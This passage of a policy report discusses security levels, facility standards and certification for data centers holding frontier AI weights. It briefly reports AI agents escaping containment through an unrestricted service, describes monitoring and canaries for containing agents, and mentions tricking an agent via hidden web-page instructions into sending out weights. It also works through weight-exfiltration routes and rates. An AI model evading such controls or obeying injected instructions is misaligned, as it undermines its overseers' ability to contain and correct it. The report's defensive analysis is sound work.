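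Critics could fairly object that the scheme relies too heavily on the tests. If testers miss a dangerous ability, the developer may send copies of the model to dozens of SL3 sites, and correcting the mistake later would not recover a stolen copy. A foreign intelligence agency could steal the model from one of these sites and wait for someone to discover how to get more out of it. Developers would also have a strong commercial reason to want the standard tier, which gives them access to more data centers.

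Supporters can reply that a single level for every model would be worse. Requiring SL4 everywhere would leave few companies able to deploy any covered model in the near future, while requiring only SL3 would give the most dangerous models too little protection. A regulator could also reduce the harm from errors by using independent testers, limiting the number of SL3 sites for the first six months, and ordering copies back to stronger sites when new techniques reveal a dangerous ability.

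That reply is convincing if the likely thief is a criminal group, since SL3 should stop most of them even when a test is wrong. It is much less convincing if the likely thief is an intelligence agency, which SL3 is not designed to stop. A government that mainly fears a rival state should therefore keep each new leading model at SL4, whatever the tests show, until published models match it.

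## Writing the facility standard

A security level specifies which attacker a site should stop, but builders also need to know what to build, and assessors need to know what to check. No published standard yet covers the whole facility. The closest official text in the United States is SP 800-239, a draft NIST published on 27 July 2026. Guo and Tomlinson wrote it as groundwork for the new technical standards for high-security AI data centers that the White House's AI Action Plan called for in July 2025. They compared AI data centers with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already had security guidance.

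### NIST's draft

Guo and Tomlinson divide the computing systems into four zones.

| Zone | What it does | Why it is hard to protect |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Admits users and administrators, passes requests to models, moves data in and out | It faces the outside world, and requests to a model are long and varied |
| Computing | Trains and runs models on densely packed chips | Several customers may share the same chips |
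| Storage | Holds training data, checkpoints and finished models | It takes in outside data and may send models out |
| Management | Configures machines, schedules jobs, watches for intruders | Its tools can control every machine |

Dividing a facility into zones lets a drafter make the same control strict in one zone and relaxed in another. For example, the customer gateway has to accept traffic from strangers, but the standard can bar that traffic from the disks that hold the weights.

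The draft lists 14 threats and challenges. Some, such as insiders, floods of requests and malicious software from suppliers, affect any large computing site. In December 2022, for example, attackers slipped a malicious component called torchtriton into PyTorch, software that many developers use to train models. Other threats depend on the hardware. If nobody clears a chip's memory between jobs, the next customer may find the previous one's data there. Researchers have corrupted the memory of graphics chips in ways that sharply reduced a model's accuracy. Some faulty chips produce wrong answers without warning, and an operator may struggle to tell such a fault from sabotage.

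Guo and Tomlinson make six recommendations. Operators should guard the access zone and log both requests and answers, monitor the whole site, and verify every user, device and program each time, even those already inside. People should give final approval for critical actions, such as putting a model into service. Jobs should be able to recover from failures, and designers should plan for security and verification from the start. The advice is sensible, but none of it includes a number or a test that a site could fail, so an assessor could not use it as a checklist.

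The related project that will cover the site, power, cooling, suppliers and staff is just as important, because an attacker can stop a training run without touching its computers. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026) reports that in October 2026 attackers took over refrigeration controllers in hundreds of French supermarkets and spoiled the stock. A data center's cooling depends on similar controllers. The report also describes drone strikes that hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026. A standard that covers only theft could leave out air defence and most of the cooling system, but one that also covers sabotage would have to include at least the cooling.

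SP 800-239 is voluntary for companies. In *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the law firm Wiley notes that earlier NIST publications became conditions of federal contracts, and expects that this one could too. The draft describes security as a responsibility shared with customers and model owners, but Wiley notes that the measures fall mainly on data center operators, which suits a facility requirement.

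### After the comment period

Comments on the draft closed on 25 September 2026, and NIST does not appear to have published a revised version or the related document on buildings and staff. The main development since then came on 16 October, when NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a separate set of ten voluntary practices concerning AI agents that exceed their instructions during training or testing. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* links these to a different recommendation in the Action Plan, on responding to incidents. A successor to SP 800-239 may have a different title, because a recent executive order told agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

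According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, operators should limit agents to network addresses on a strict allowlist and route that traffic through a monitored gateway. They should discard the machines after a single use where possible, and watch especially closely any channel through which an agent could copy weights or run a model unobserved. They should also plant canaries, which are bait placed outside an agent's bounds to raise an alarm if the agent touches it. Before restarting agents after an incident, operators should confirm that the monitors, allowlists and shutdown switches work.

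These measures are much closer to a usable standard than SP 800-239, and they address the summer's failures. But an allowlist would have to be thorough. OpenAI's agents escaped in July through a service that had its own internet connection, so restricting only the machines they started on would not have contained them. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that the agencies want operators to assume agents will frequently find and exploit such gaps.

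The practices define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise its operator's controls. If an outsider hides instructions in a web page and an agent obeys them, the agencies treat the action as instructed. Tricking an agent into sending out the weights would therefore count as an ordinary cybersecurity incident. A facility standard should cover both kinds of incident, since the weights leave the facility either way.

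### Why ordinary standards fall short

The Foundation for American Innovation compared the most widely used security standards with the needs of a data center that a single company owns and uses to train frontier models. This is the simplest case, because rented clusters and inference would add more problems. The survey included NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, AI Risk Management Framework, SP 800-53 and SP 800-171; ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security; SOC 2, a common audit of service companies; and the Cloud Security Alliance's control lists.

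The first difficulty is that traffic inside a training cluster is hard to inspect. An ordinary company inspects data as it enters or leaves the building and as it moves between sections of its internal network. In a training cluster, thousands of chips exchange intermediate results throughout the run. The network connecting the chips has no place to inspect those messages, and stopping to examine them would slow the whole run. An intruder inside the cluster may therefore move from machine to machine without being inspected, so the standard has to concentrate on the cluster's boundary and on which programs are allowed to run within it.

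Servers also contain baseboard management controllers, small computers that let administrators restart, repair or update a machine remotely. They work independently of the main operating system and can change how the server starts. Someone who takes over the network connecting these controllers could spread through the cluster without logging in to an ordinary account. The Foundation for American Innovation wants operators to give this network their highest level of protection.

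Firmware, the software built into a component, is a related weakness. Guo and Tomlinson warn that malicious firmware can survive reinstalling the operating system and even replacing the disk. Every accelerator, network card and switch has its own firmware. Ordinary buyers have little power to demand changes because so few companies supply AI hardware.

Guo and Tomlinson report that hardware in very large AI data centers fails daily, and sometimes hourly, so developers save checkpoints often enough to resume a training run after a failure. Each checkpoint is a portable copy of the model, so keeping many copies in several places, as people do with ordinary backups, makes the model easier to steal. If an attacker alters a checkpoint, the developer may also resume training from a sabotaged version. The standard should require operators to encrypt and sign checkpoints, limit how many they keep,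 and restrict access to the storage as tightly as access to the finished weights.

The usual response to a break-in is to disconnect the suspicious machine, but in a large cluster this can halt a job running on thousands of others. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that the cost of lost computing time complicates the decision. A standard could settle this in advance by listing the alarms that require an operator to stop the job.

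### Starting from an existing baseline

Drafters can still build on existing standards. NIST has selected low, moderate and high baselines from SP 800-53, its catalogue of controls, according to how much harm a breach would do. An overlay starts from one of these baselines and adjusts it for a particular kind of system. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends an overlay on the high baseline.

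NIST's draft overlay for supercomputers, *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (SP 800-234; Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025), indicates how much adjustment might be necessary. It adds one control to the 287 in the moderate baseline and gives special guidance or explanations for 60 of them, organised by the same four zones. Nearly four-fifths of the controls therefore needed no change, at least for scientific machines. That supports reusing the catalogue, though a control that applies to an AI cluster as written may still be too weak against a foreign intelligence agency.

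Guo and colleagues chose the moderate baseline so that their overlay would suit a wide range of systems without slowing them down. NIST (2026) also assumed that an organisation had already adopted the moderate baseline in a discussion draft for a separate series of overlays on the use of AI, though it invited alternatives. The moderate baseline is reasonable for a university supercomputer or a company using someone else's model. The high baseline is a better starting point for a building that holds weights worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and the AI Diffusion Rule had already used it by requiring FedRAMP High.

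The European standards body ETSI has published a specification, TS 104 033, for the computers themselves. Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* reports that it prohibits remote access to root accounts, which have complete control of a machine. AI computing platforms must support secure boot, which checks that nobody has altered the system's components. They should also separate customers who share a chip, tie decryption to particular hardware and protect their logs from alteration.

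ETSI's specification also includes a "model bill of materials", a verifiable record of how a developer built and trained a model. If the record included total training compute, an inference site could use it to check whether a model falls under the facility requirement. The specification mainly concerns hardware and software, so it would still need requirements for guards, staff and construction.

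### What the main controls do

Thiergart and colleagues' draft for SL5, RAND's highest security level, contains the most detailed measures. It too is an overlay on SP 800-53, and most of its controls could also work at lower levels in a milder form.

In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues put every machine with direct access to the weights in a "weight enclave", an isolated part of the network inside one building. Machines there run only software that staff have tested and cryptographically signed, so an intruder who takes over a researcher's account elsewhere cannot start an unapproved program in the enclave to copy the weights. The restriction also slows down legitimate work. The draft bans interactive coding inside the enclave, so a researcher whose training run goes wrong cannot open a console and try a quick fix. Prototypes and experiments run elsewhere on the protected network, with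 AI-written code confined to machines that have few privileges, a useful precaution against AI agents as well as human intruders.

For two-person approval, the operator can split a cryptographic secret between two employees so that neither can unlock the weights alone. This stops a single disgruntled employee, or a spy who has stolen one person's credentials, but not two people working together. NIST's catalogue suggests rotating the duty among employees to make collusion harder, and warns that waiting for a second person can be dangerous in an emergency. A standard should therefore require two people's approval to copy weights or change the enclave's software, but let any one approver cut a connection or halt a run.

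**Encryption in use.** Weights are fairly easy to encrypt on disks and network links, but a chip has to decrypt them to calculate with them. Confidential computing hides the decrypted weights from the rest of the machine. This guards against a compromised server, and it means that a developer renting a cluster does not have to trust the provider completely. Current chips do not protect weights well enough for SL5. Thiergart and colleagues report that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the server's main processor for part of this protection, and that manufacturers do not claim their chips resist physical attacks. An attacker might also combine several permitted operations to leak data that no single one would release. Better hardware takes years to develop, so nobody could comply with a rule that demanded full protection immediately.

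The attestation, a signed statement that unlocks the weights, should cover each chip's firmware. A separate computer checks that firmware against an approved list. This check can reveal a substituted machine or altered firmware, even if the attacker controls the server around the chip, but it cannot show that the approved firmware is free of flaws. Each legitimate update also requires a new entry on the list, and a mistake in the list could lock thousands of chips out of a run.

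Baseboard controllers should have their own isolated management network that only a few administrators can reach, and only from dedicated machines. An intruder in the ordinary network then has no route to the controllers. However, suppliers often diagnose faults remotely, and under a strict standard they would have to send an engineer or work through a supervised connection, which could leave broken machines idle for longer.

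**Staff vetting.** Thiergart and colleagues sort employees into five tiers. Checks range from basic ones in the lowest tier to interviews with the candidate and with verified references in the top two. Only people in the highest tier may enter the protected areas without an escort, and at least two of them must be present at all times. A site where hardware fails every hour would therefore need teams of highly vetted technicians around the clock. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private employer's checks are good enough against a leading intelligence service, and they leave open whether the government would have to help. A law could settle this by giving certified facilities access to official vetting.

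**Physical and electromagnetic shielding.** Electronic equipment gives off radio signals and draws varying amounts of power, and a skilled listener nearby may be able to reconstruct some of the data from either. TEMPEST is the US government's name for the countermeasures. The SL5 draft calls for a continuous enclosure of walls, floor and ceiling, with radio shielding and equipment that smooths the power supply, and it bans wireless devices. Interlocking doors at each entrance stop someone from following an employee in. Shielding does not prevent theft over the network, which will usually be easier, so it makes sense only once the operator has closed the easier routes. Shielding is also hard to add later, because every cooling pipe and power cable has to pass through the enclosure without leaving a gap.

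### Limiting outgoing data

A cap on outgoing data works even if an attacker has defeated other defences. Take the two-terabyte model from the deployment example:

2 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits per byte = 1.6 × 10¹³ bits

1.6 × 10¹³ bits ÷ 100 million bits per second = 160,000 seconds ≈ 1.9 days

| Outgoing limit | Time to send the whole model |
|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 4.4 hours |
| 100 Mbit/s | 1.9 days |
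| 10 Mbit/s | 18.5 days |
| 1 Mbit/s | 185 days |

At 100 Mbit/s, the speed of an ordinary home connection, a thief could copy all the model weights over a weekend. A limit of 1 Mbit/s would just satisfy the six-month test in the AI Diffusion Rule. Thiergart and colleagues want a physical restriction at the boundary of the enclave, because an intruder could change a limit set only in software.

The cap slows a theft, which helps only if someone notices it. A slow connection is also easy to monitor. At 1 Mbit/s, no more than 10.8 gigabytes can leave in a day, so the operator could store all of it and search it for anything unusual, which would be impossible with the traffic between the chips.

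An attacker could steal the weights in less than 185 days. Compressing them to four bits each first would halve the time to about 93 days. An attacker with access to ten sites could copy a different tenth of the weights from each and finish in 18.5 days. The standard should therefore limit the combined outflow from all the sites that hold a model, or set a lower cap for each site as the number of sites grows. Network limits would not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk.

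Developers sometimes have good reasons to move large amounts of data. Guo and Tomlinson note that Microsoft links separate data centers with dedicated fibre to train a model together. A site that sent out one set of updates a day, as large as the two-terabyte model, would need an average of about 185 Mbit/s, or 185 times the stricter limit. Thiergart and colleagues would move anything above the cap on encrypted physical media. As a speculative example, they suggest that sites using reinforcement learning might exchange updates this way once a day. Developers whose methods need constant communication would have to train in one building.

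### Why serving users makes the limit harder to hold

A limit of 1 Mbit/s allows 125,000 bytes to leave each second, enough for 625 simultaneous chatbot users if each receives 200 one-byte characters a second. A service with 100,000 simultaneous users would need 160 Mbit/s. At that speed the whole model could leave in about 28 hours, so a cap on total flow high enough for such a service would do little to slow a thief.

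The operator can still restrict what passes and who receives it. The machines holding the weights could send their output to a gateway that accepts only text and limits each account to 200 characters a second. A thief who controlled those machines would then have to send the weights disguised as answers to accounts he also controlled. Sending two terabytes would take more than three years with 100 accounts and just under 12 days with 10,000. Both times assume that each character carries a full byte of the model, but readable text carries less, so the theft would take longer. The operator might also notice thousands of accounts receiving nonsense.

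This protection depends on keeping the gateway separate from the machines behind it, because the limits on each account disappear if one intruder or administrator controls both. Images and video are harder to handle than text because they contain far more data and leave more room for hidden data. Agents create a further problem because they may need to send files to other companies' systems.

Guo and Tomlinson mention limits on data entering and leaving as an option for "some high-security AI data centers", but suggest no figure. Thiergart and colleagues avoid the conflict with serving the public because their network has no outside connection and supports only use inside the company. A standard for commercial inference therefore cannot copy the SL5 draft unchanged. It should set a strict cap on every connection that does not serve customers, and require a separate, monitored gateway for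 connections that do.

### Prescriptive and outcome-based rules

A prescriptive rule, such as the AI Diffusion Rule's ban on windows in server areas, specifies what to install or do. An outcome-based rule sets a result and lets the company decide how to achieve it, as the European code of practice mostly does. According to Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*, an Illinois law will require covered developers to adopt safeguards that protect their weights from theft, tampering and unauthorised access from 1 January 2027. A duty this broad lets developers choose their safeguards but gives an assessor little to check.

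Under a prescriptive standard, two assessors inspecting the same site should reach the same conclusion, and builders can order equipment without guessing what the regulator will accept. But details written for one kind of building may not suit another. For example, the government rules that Thiergart and colleagues adapt require guards to respond to an alarm within five minutes if secret material is in the open, and within 15 minutes if it is locked in an approved container. A running server does not clearly fit either category. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that the government may need to update these rules for AI data centers.

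Outcome-based rules let facilities adopt better technology, which matters when chips change every year or two. But nobody can test directly whether a site would stop a foreign intelligence agency, and a site with no known thefts may have failed to detect one. Companies competing to release models also have a reason to interpret a vague requirement leniently.

The standard should probably require outcomes where they can be measured and prescribe specific safeguards elsewhere. The six-month test is a good template for outcome requirements. It sets a clear result, adjusts automatically to the size of the model and does not specify a brand of equipment. Two-person approval and a separate management network are better as fixed rules, because no comparable test measures how trustworthy an employee is or how far an intruder would get. An operator could propose a substitute but should need approval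 before relying on it.

Many of the controls that a facility standard could borrow from SP 800-53 contain blanks for the organisation to fill in, including the list of actions that need two people. Thiergart and colleagues fill in some of the blanks but leave that list to each company. This works in a voluntary standard, whose users presumably want it to succeed, but under a mandatory one a company could comply by filling the blanks with weak requirements. The regulator should therefore fill in every blank that affects access to the weights.

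### A standard that rises by tier

The same controls can become stricter as the security level rises. The SL5 column below follows Thiergart and colleagues' draft. The SL3 and SL4 columns are a possible starting point for a drafter, because no official text assigns the controls to those levels in this way.

| Control | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paths to the weights | A few approved programs, with a record of every access | An enclave that runs only signed software | The same, on a network with no outside connection |
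| Outgoing data | A cap and alarm on each connection; a gateway for customers | Combined cap that meets the six-month test; a separately controlled gateway | A physical limit; larger transfers on encrypted media |
| Approval | Two people to copy weights | Two people to copy weights or change enclave software | The same, including one person from the highest vetting tier |
| Encryption and attestation | Encrypted storage and links; secure boot | Encryption in use; attestation before the release of keys | Protection that also resists physical attacks on the chip |
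| Management network | Separate from ordinary traffic | Dedicated machines for administrators; checks on firmware suppliers | The same, with physical inspection of components |
| Staff | Background checks | Interviews and continuing monitoring | Highest tier only, in pairs; escorts for everyone else |
| Building | Guards, alarms and no windows | Interlocking doors; space and structure for later shielding | Full shielding and a continuous enclosure |

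A well-run data center could adopt most SL3 measures without rebuilding. The SL4 measures would change how researchers work, and they depend on chips that can keep data encrypted during use. SL5 would require hardware that is not yet on the market and, in most cases, a new building.

The table also limits which models can serve the public. An operator could run a commercial service through a gateway at SL3 or SL4, but not on the disconnected network that Thiergart and colleagues describe for SL5. RAND's separate design for inference sites allows limited connections, so a legislator who wanted outside customers to use an SL5 model would need a different standard for deployment than for training. The agencies' October practices for agents would be useful at every level.

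## Certifying a facility and keeping it certified

A written standard protects a model only if someone checks that the facility meets it and continues to meet it. Three American schemes already do some of this checking. FedRAMP approves cloud services for federal agencies, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) covers defence contractors, and intelligence agencies accredit rooms for classified work. A drafter could borrow most of a procedure from these schemes and learn some of what slows certification down.

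### From the drawings to the decision

Certification should start before construction, because shielding and interlocking doors are hard to add later. For a room that will hold classified intelligence, the accrediting official approves a construction security plan before work begins. The plan covers builders and materials as well as the design, since a spy on the crew could hide a device inside a wall. An existing data center has missed that step and may never be able to qualify above SL3.

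At the design stage, the operator and the assessor should also agree on how to prove that each control works. *Certified Safe* proposes an approval scheme for AI models in which the regulator lists each requirement and the applicant plans an experiment to meet it. This method may suit facilities better, because an assessor can test a door or a network limit more conclusively than a model's safety.

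The operator then compiles the evidence. FedRAMP (2026) requires a cloud provider to explain how it implemented and checked each requirement and what the assessment found. The evidence must also be recent. An applicant for the entry-level class must have verified the whole package within the previous seven days. An outside assessment is optional for that class, but any the applicant supplies should be less than three months old. An assessor can refresh one that is three to nine months old by reviewing only what has changed.

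During the on-site inspection, assessors check that the building matches the documents. They can compare the serial numbers in server cabinets with the inventory, set off a perimeter alarm at three in the morning to time the guards' response, and try to send data out faster than the cap allows.

Next, before any real weights arrive, hired testers should try to break in. The operator could place a dummy file the size of the model in the weight enclave and give the testers an ordinary employee's account. This test can be fairly realistic at SL3, because a hired team could match the small group of professionals in RAND's definition of that level. Imitating the far larger operations at SL4 and SL5 would be impractical, so certificates at those levels would rest mostly on analysis. The testers' report would show attackers how to break in, so the regulator should protect it as carefully as the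 weights.

The regulator could then approve the site, refuse it, or approve it on condition that the operator fixes certain faults. Under CMMC, contractors at the second level may leave some requirements unmet for up to 180 days if they have a plan to meet them, according to the Department of War's *About CMMC*. A facility requirement should allow this only for faults that do not expose the weights, since a thief might need only days to copy them.

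Approving a site should also be separate from approving its use for a particular model, so that one inspection can serve many customers while each model still goes only to a site with a high enough security level. FedRAMP makes a similar distinction. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), FedRAMP now calls its approval a "certification" so that nobody confuses it with a federal agency's own authorisation to operate a system.

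### Who should inspect and who should decide

| Assessor | Independence | Skill | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator | Weak, because failure costs it money | Knows the site best | Fastest |
| A private firm the operator pays | Moderate, because the firm wants repeat business | Good on ordinary security, less certain on AI clusters and foreign spies | Depends on how many firms qualify |
| A government body | Strong, unless the government is a major customer | Best knowledge of intelligence agencies, but may struggle to match private salaries | Slow without enough staff |

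Self-assessment with penalties for lying costs little, but the penalties can come long after a thief would have had time to find an unprotected model. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) describes a case against two related aerospace companies, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace. The Justice Department alleged that they had claimed payment while knowingly failing to meet cybersecurity requirements, and that they had submitted inaccurate assessments. The alleged conduct began in January 2018, and the settlement came in November 2026.

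Private assessors need vetting themselves. CMMC sets 12 requirements for them, and a private accreditation body, the Cyber AB, is responsible for ensuring that they meet ten of these (DoD OIG, 2025). The Pentagon's inspector general concluded that the department had failed to implement the process effectively. The audit examined 11 of the 48 firms authorised by September 2023 and found that two had not signed the required agreement and code of conduct, ExecutiveGov reported. Mondaq's *DoD Audit Flags Weaknesses in Cybersecurity Certification Vetting Heightening Compliance Risks* adds that four were approved without anyone confirming their quality managers' qualifications. These failures make the firms' certificates harder to trust, though they do not prove that any firm carried out a poor assessment.

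The Cyber AB defends the private market as "the converse of bureaucracy", though it accepts that the programme could cut duplicate paperwork and inconsistent interpretations. It has an obvious interest in defending that market, but private firms can expand faster than a government office, and a facility requirement would need some of that capacity in its first years.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes another option. It criticises Executive Order 14409 for letting the director of the National Security Agency both set the standard for covered models and decide which models meet it. It would use federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors and leave the final decision to government agencies. These centers have secure buildings and cleared staff, and their contracts restrict outside work,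 so they do not depend on AI developers for money. Their dependence on the government is a weakness, however, if officials want a particular model approved quickly.

For SL3 sites, the regulator should probably assign a private assessor and pay it from fees, so that operators cannot shop for a lenient one. For SL4 and above, a research center or government team should inspect, because private firms know less about how intelligence agencies work. The highest level of CMMC offers a precedent, since a Defense Department assessment center was to check contractors every three years against 24 requirements beyond the usual 110, according to SecurityWeek. At every level, the regulator should make the final decision.

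### How CMMC ran short of assessors

The Defense Department introduced CMMC in 2020 to make contractors pass outside assessments before they could win certain contracts. HSToday's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026) reports that a 2021 review cut the program's five levels to three and allowed many more contractors to assess themselves. The first phase began on 10 November 2025 with self-assessments. Outside assessments were due to begin a year later in the second phase, but the department suspended that phase on 13 July 2026.

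The department had expected about 80,000 companies to need an outside assessment, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements for Defense Contractors* (2026). By June 2026, assessors had issued about 1,600 certificates at the second level, 2% of that number. PreVeil, a company that sells compliance software, reported 105 authorised assessment firms. If all 80,000 companies had needed a new certificate every three years, each firm would have had to complete about 254 assessments a year, roughly one every working day. In Host's *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (2026), experts said the programme needed thousands of assessors. Congress's audit office, the GAO, had also found that the department had no plan for a shortage.

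CNA's *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits* (2026) reported that small suppliers complained about costs and long waits for audits. Many also did not know which information they had to protect. Witnesses told a House subcommittee on 18 November that inconsistent labels led companies to secure whole sets of documents when only a small part was sensitive, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*. The Pentagon's pause of the audit rule was still in effect then, although Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) had reported in October that a task force had outlined several reforms.

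A facility requirement should avoid most of these problems because it would cover far fewer sites and protect something much easier to identify. Suppose a full inspection takes eight people six weeks and each assessor works 45 weeks a year. Inspecting 30 buildings a year would take 32 assessors, and inspecting 180 would take 192. Those numbers are manageable, but the assessors would need to understand AI clusters, building security and foreign intelligence, and few people know all three. The CMMC firms mainly check a catalogue of controls for ordinary company networks. Regulators should train and approve the first assessors before the law requires any operator to hold a certificate.

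### FedRAMP's new classes

In 2026, FedRAMP replaced its Low, Moderate and High levels with four classes. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) announced that "20x", a certification path FedRAMP had been piloting, was now widely available. The dates below come from a July update by FedRAMP (2026), and the match between Class D and High comes from Mondaq's *FedRAMP Solicits Public Comment on Overhaul to Incident Communications Procedures* (2026).

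| Class | Replaces | 20x applications |
|---|---|---|
| A | FedRAMP Ready, a preliminary status | Opened 3 August 2026 |
| B | Low | Opened 31 August 2026 |
| C | Moderate | Opened 31 August 2026 |
| D | High | Pilot planned for late 2026, full opening for early 2027 |

Class A lets a company enter with an existing audit, such as a SOC 2 report from the past year. Once the company has a federal customer, it must begin moving to a higher class within 12 months. This gets new services started quickly, but a facility requirement should not copy it, because the first model a facility holds could be as valuable as any later one.

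The AI Diffusion Rule required security consistent with FedRAMP High, a label that FedRAMP has retired. In its *Changelog* (2026), FedRAMP expected to support its new rules until the end of 2028, and a data center designed in 2027 could easily operate for many years after that. A law that refers to another scheme should therefore specify the edition and what happens when the scheme changes.

The agency that runs FedRAMP said in 2025 that it had cut the wait for approval from more than a year to about five weeks. The five-week figure probably excludes the months a company spends preparing for and undergoing assessment. A new facility's review could run during construction, so even a slow review need not delay opening much if the operator applies early.

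Certified systems can still be breached. In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to forge logins and read email at the State and Commerce Departments, although Microsoft's cloud email service had FedRAMP approval. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel, concluded in 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion. The key dated from 2016, and Microsoft should have retired it years earlier. One case cannot show whether certified systems suffer fewer breaches than others, but it suggests assessors should trace every key that could unlock a model's weights, including old keys and those the operator keeps elsewhere.

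### Dividing the duties

In a rented cluster, one company may run the building, another may own the servers and a third may train the model. Security controls can be missed if each company assumes that another is responsible for them. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Defense Companies Accelerate CMMC Level 2 Certifications as DoW Continues Three-Year Rollout* cites an Amazon Web Services post about this problem. Even if the cloud service has FedRAMP approval, customers have to work out which controls Amazon covers and which they must provide.

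| Company | Main duties | What should happen if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Building operator | Guards, doors, visitors, power and cooling | The regulator suspends the affected area until the operator or compute provider fixes the fault |
| Compute provider | Servers, networks, firmware, administrators and records of jobs | It loses the certificate and must stop accepting covered work |
| Developer | Its own staff and code, a register of copies, approval to move weights | It loses permission to use covered models there, but the site keeps its certificate |

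The compute provider should hold the certificate, because it deals with the other two companies and controls the machines that store the weights. It could hire a guard company but would still answer to the regulator for the guards' work. FedRAMP similarly holds cloud providers responsible for the accuracy of their applications, even if a consultant or assessor supplied the information. Providers must also submit their own applications. FedRAMP used to let assessors submit them, but this caused confusion about who was responsible for them.

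A developer should be able to rely on a valid certificate unless it knows of a fault. In the ILC case, the government also alleged that the companies had stored sensitive documents with a cloud provider without checking that the provider met the required standard. A public register of certified facilities would make that check easy. The register need not give addresses or describe defences, since those details could help an attacker.

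Contracts should also require each company to tell the others about a serious fault within hours. Otherwise, a developer might keep sending checkpoints to a building whose operator has already found an intruder.

### Hardware that changes after the inspection

Hardware in a very large cluster can fail every hour, so technicians might replace 8,760 parts in a year. The machines an assessor inspected in January may be quite different by December. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, wants CMMC to depend less on assessments at a single point in time, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026).

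More frequent spot checks would help reveal careless maintenance but are a poor way to find a spy's implant. Suppose a site has 10,000 servers and an inspector examines 300 at random. If 1% of the servers have unapproved firmware, the chance of missing them all is about 0.99³⁰⁰, or 5%. If an attacker has altered only one server, the chance of missing it is 97%. Each machine should therefore have to pass attestation before it can receive the keys to the weights. Inspectors could then concentrate on whether the attestation system works.

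The amount of review should depend on the change. A technician could replace a failed part with an identical one and just record the swap. An assessor should review a new chip model or network layout before it handles covered weights. Moving a wall or adding an entrance would require another inspection. FedRAMP's procedure for refreshing an assessment is a good model because the assessor looks only at what has changed.

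Urgent security updates need an exception. If attackers are already exploiting a flaw, waiting a week for permission to fix it could be more dangerous than a faulty update. The operator should be able to install the manufacturer's signed update immediately, notify the regulator within a day and undergo a review afterwards.

Even with this monitoring, the certificate should expire. Under CMMC, a self-assessment at the second level lasts three years but lapses if the contractor does not confirm its compliance each year. Officials review classified rooms at least every five years and can suspend or revoke their accreditation sooner. Because AI hardware changes quickly, a facility should probably have an outside inspection every year and a complete reassessment, including attempted break-ins, every two or three. The regulator should also be able to inspect without warning.

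### Losing the certificate during a training run

Suppose the 100,000-chip cluster described earlier is on day 20 of a 29-day training run when an inspector finds a serious fault. At $1.80 per chip-hour, each idle day costs $4.32 million. The developer may be unable to move the run elsewhere, since few other certified clusters are likely to have 100,000 free chips. Stopping the run also does not secure the weights, because the latest checkpoint is still in the building.

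The response should therefore depend on the danger to the weights, since a rule that always shut runs down or always let them finish would be a poor one.

- If the operator has missed a filing deadline, the run can continue while it corrects the paperwork.
- If a control has failed but there is no sign of an intruder, the operator should cut outside connections, add guards or other temporary protection, and fix the fault by a short deadline. Training needs few outside connections, so the run may be able to continue.
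- If an intruder may have reached the weights, the operator should stop the run, preserve the evidence and encrypt the latest checkpoint with new keys held elsewhere. Training can resume once investigators know how the intruder got in and the operator has closed the route.

The third case could cost tens of millions of dollars, so the developer will press the regulator to classify it as the second. The rule should define each case before a run begins and name an official who can decide within hours which case applies. It should also allow a quick appeal and keep the protective measures in force until the appeal ends.

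Penalties should not discourage operators from reporting their own faults. If every reported fault ended a run, staff would have a strong reason to hide problems until the run finished. An operator that reports promptly and protects the weights should keep its certificate if it can fix the fault, while one that conceals an intrusion should lose it. If a facility loses its certificate for good, its weights should also be removed under supervision, because old checkpoints and backups would otherwise remain in a building nobody inspects.

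An inference site is easier to shut down if the developer has copies of the model at another certified site, because it can send customers' requests there and delete the local weights. A developer with only one certified site would have to interrupt its service, so it has a good reason to certify a second.

### What the audits of 2026 could supply

Illinois's frontier safety law provides for annual audits of developers. Auditors already examining a developer's records could check that its list of model copies is complete and that each copy is at a certified site. They would be less useful for judging the sites themselves, since an auditor of company procedures may know little about firmware or radio shielding. California's registry of AI auditors could help a regulator find candidates, but the Pentagon's trouble with vetting shows that a list is not enough. The regulator would need to test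 the candidates' skills and check for conflicts of interest.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators who work inside a company all year could notice a change that an annual audit would miss, such as researchers copying weights to an unregistered machine. But the companies made these promises voluntarily and could limit what the evaluators see.

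The voluntary White House accord of 29 September also provides for outside auditors, along with internal controls and a board committee. An auditor's bad report would not by itself stop a training run. A facility requirement could make these auditors and evaluators report serious security faults to the regulator, but it would also have to give them access to the buildings. Anthropic and OpenAI rent much of their computing power, and an evaluator invited by a developer has no automatic right to enter another company's data center.

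## Checking that no large run happens elsewhere

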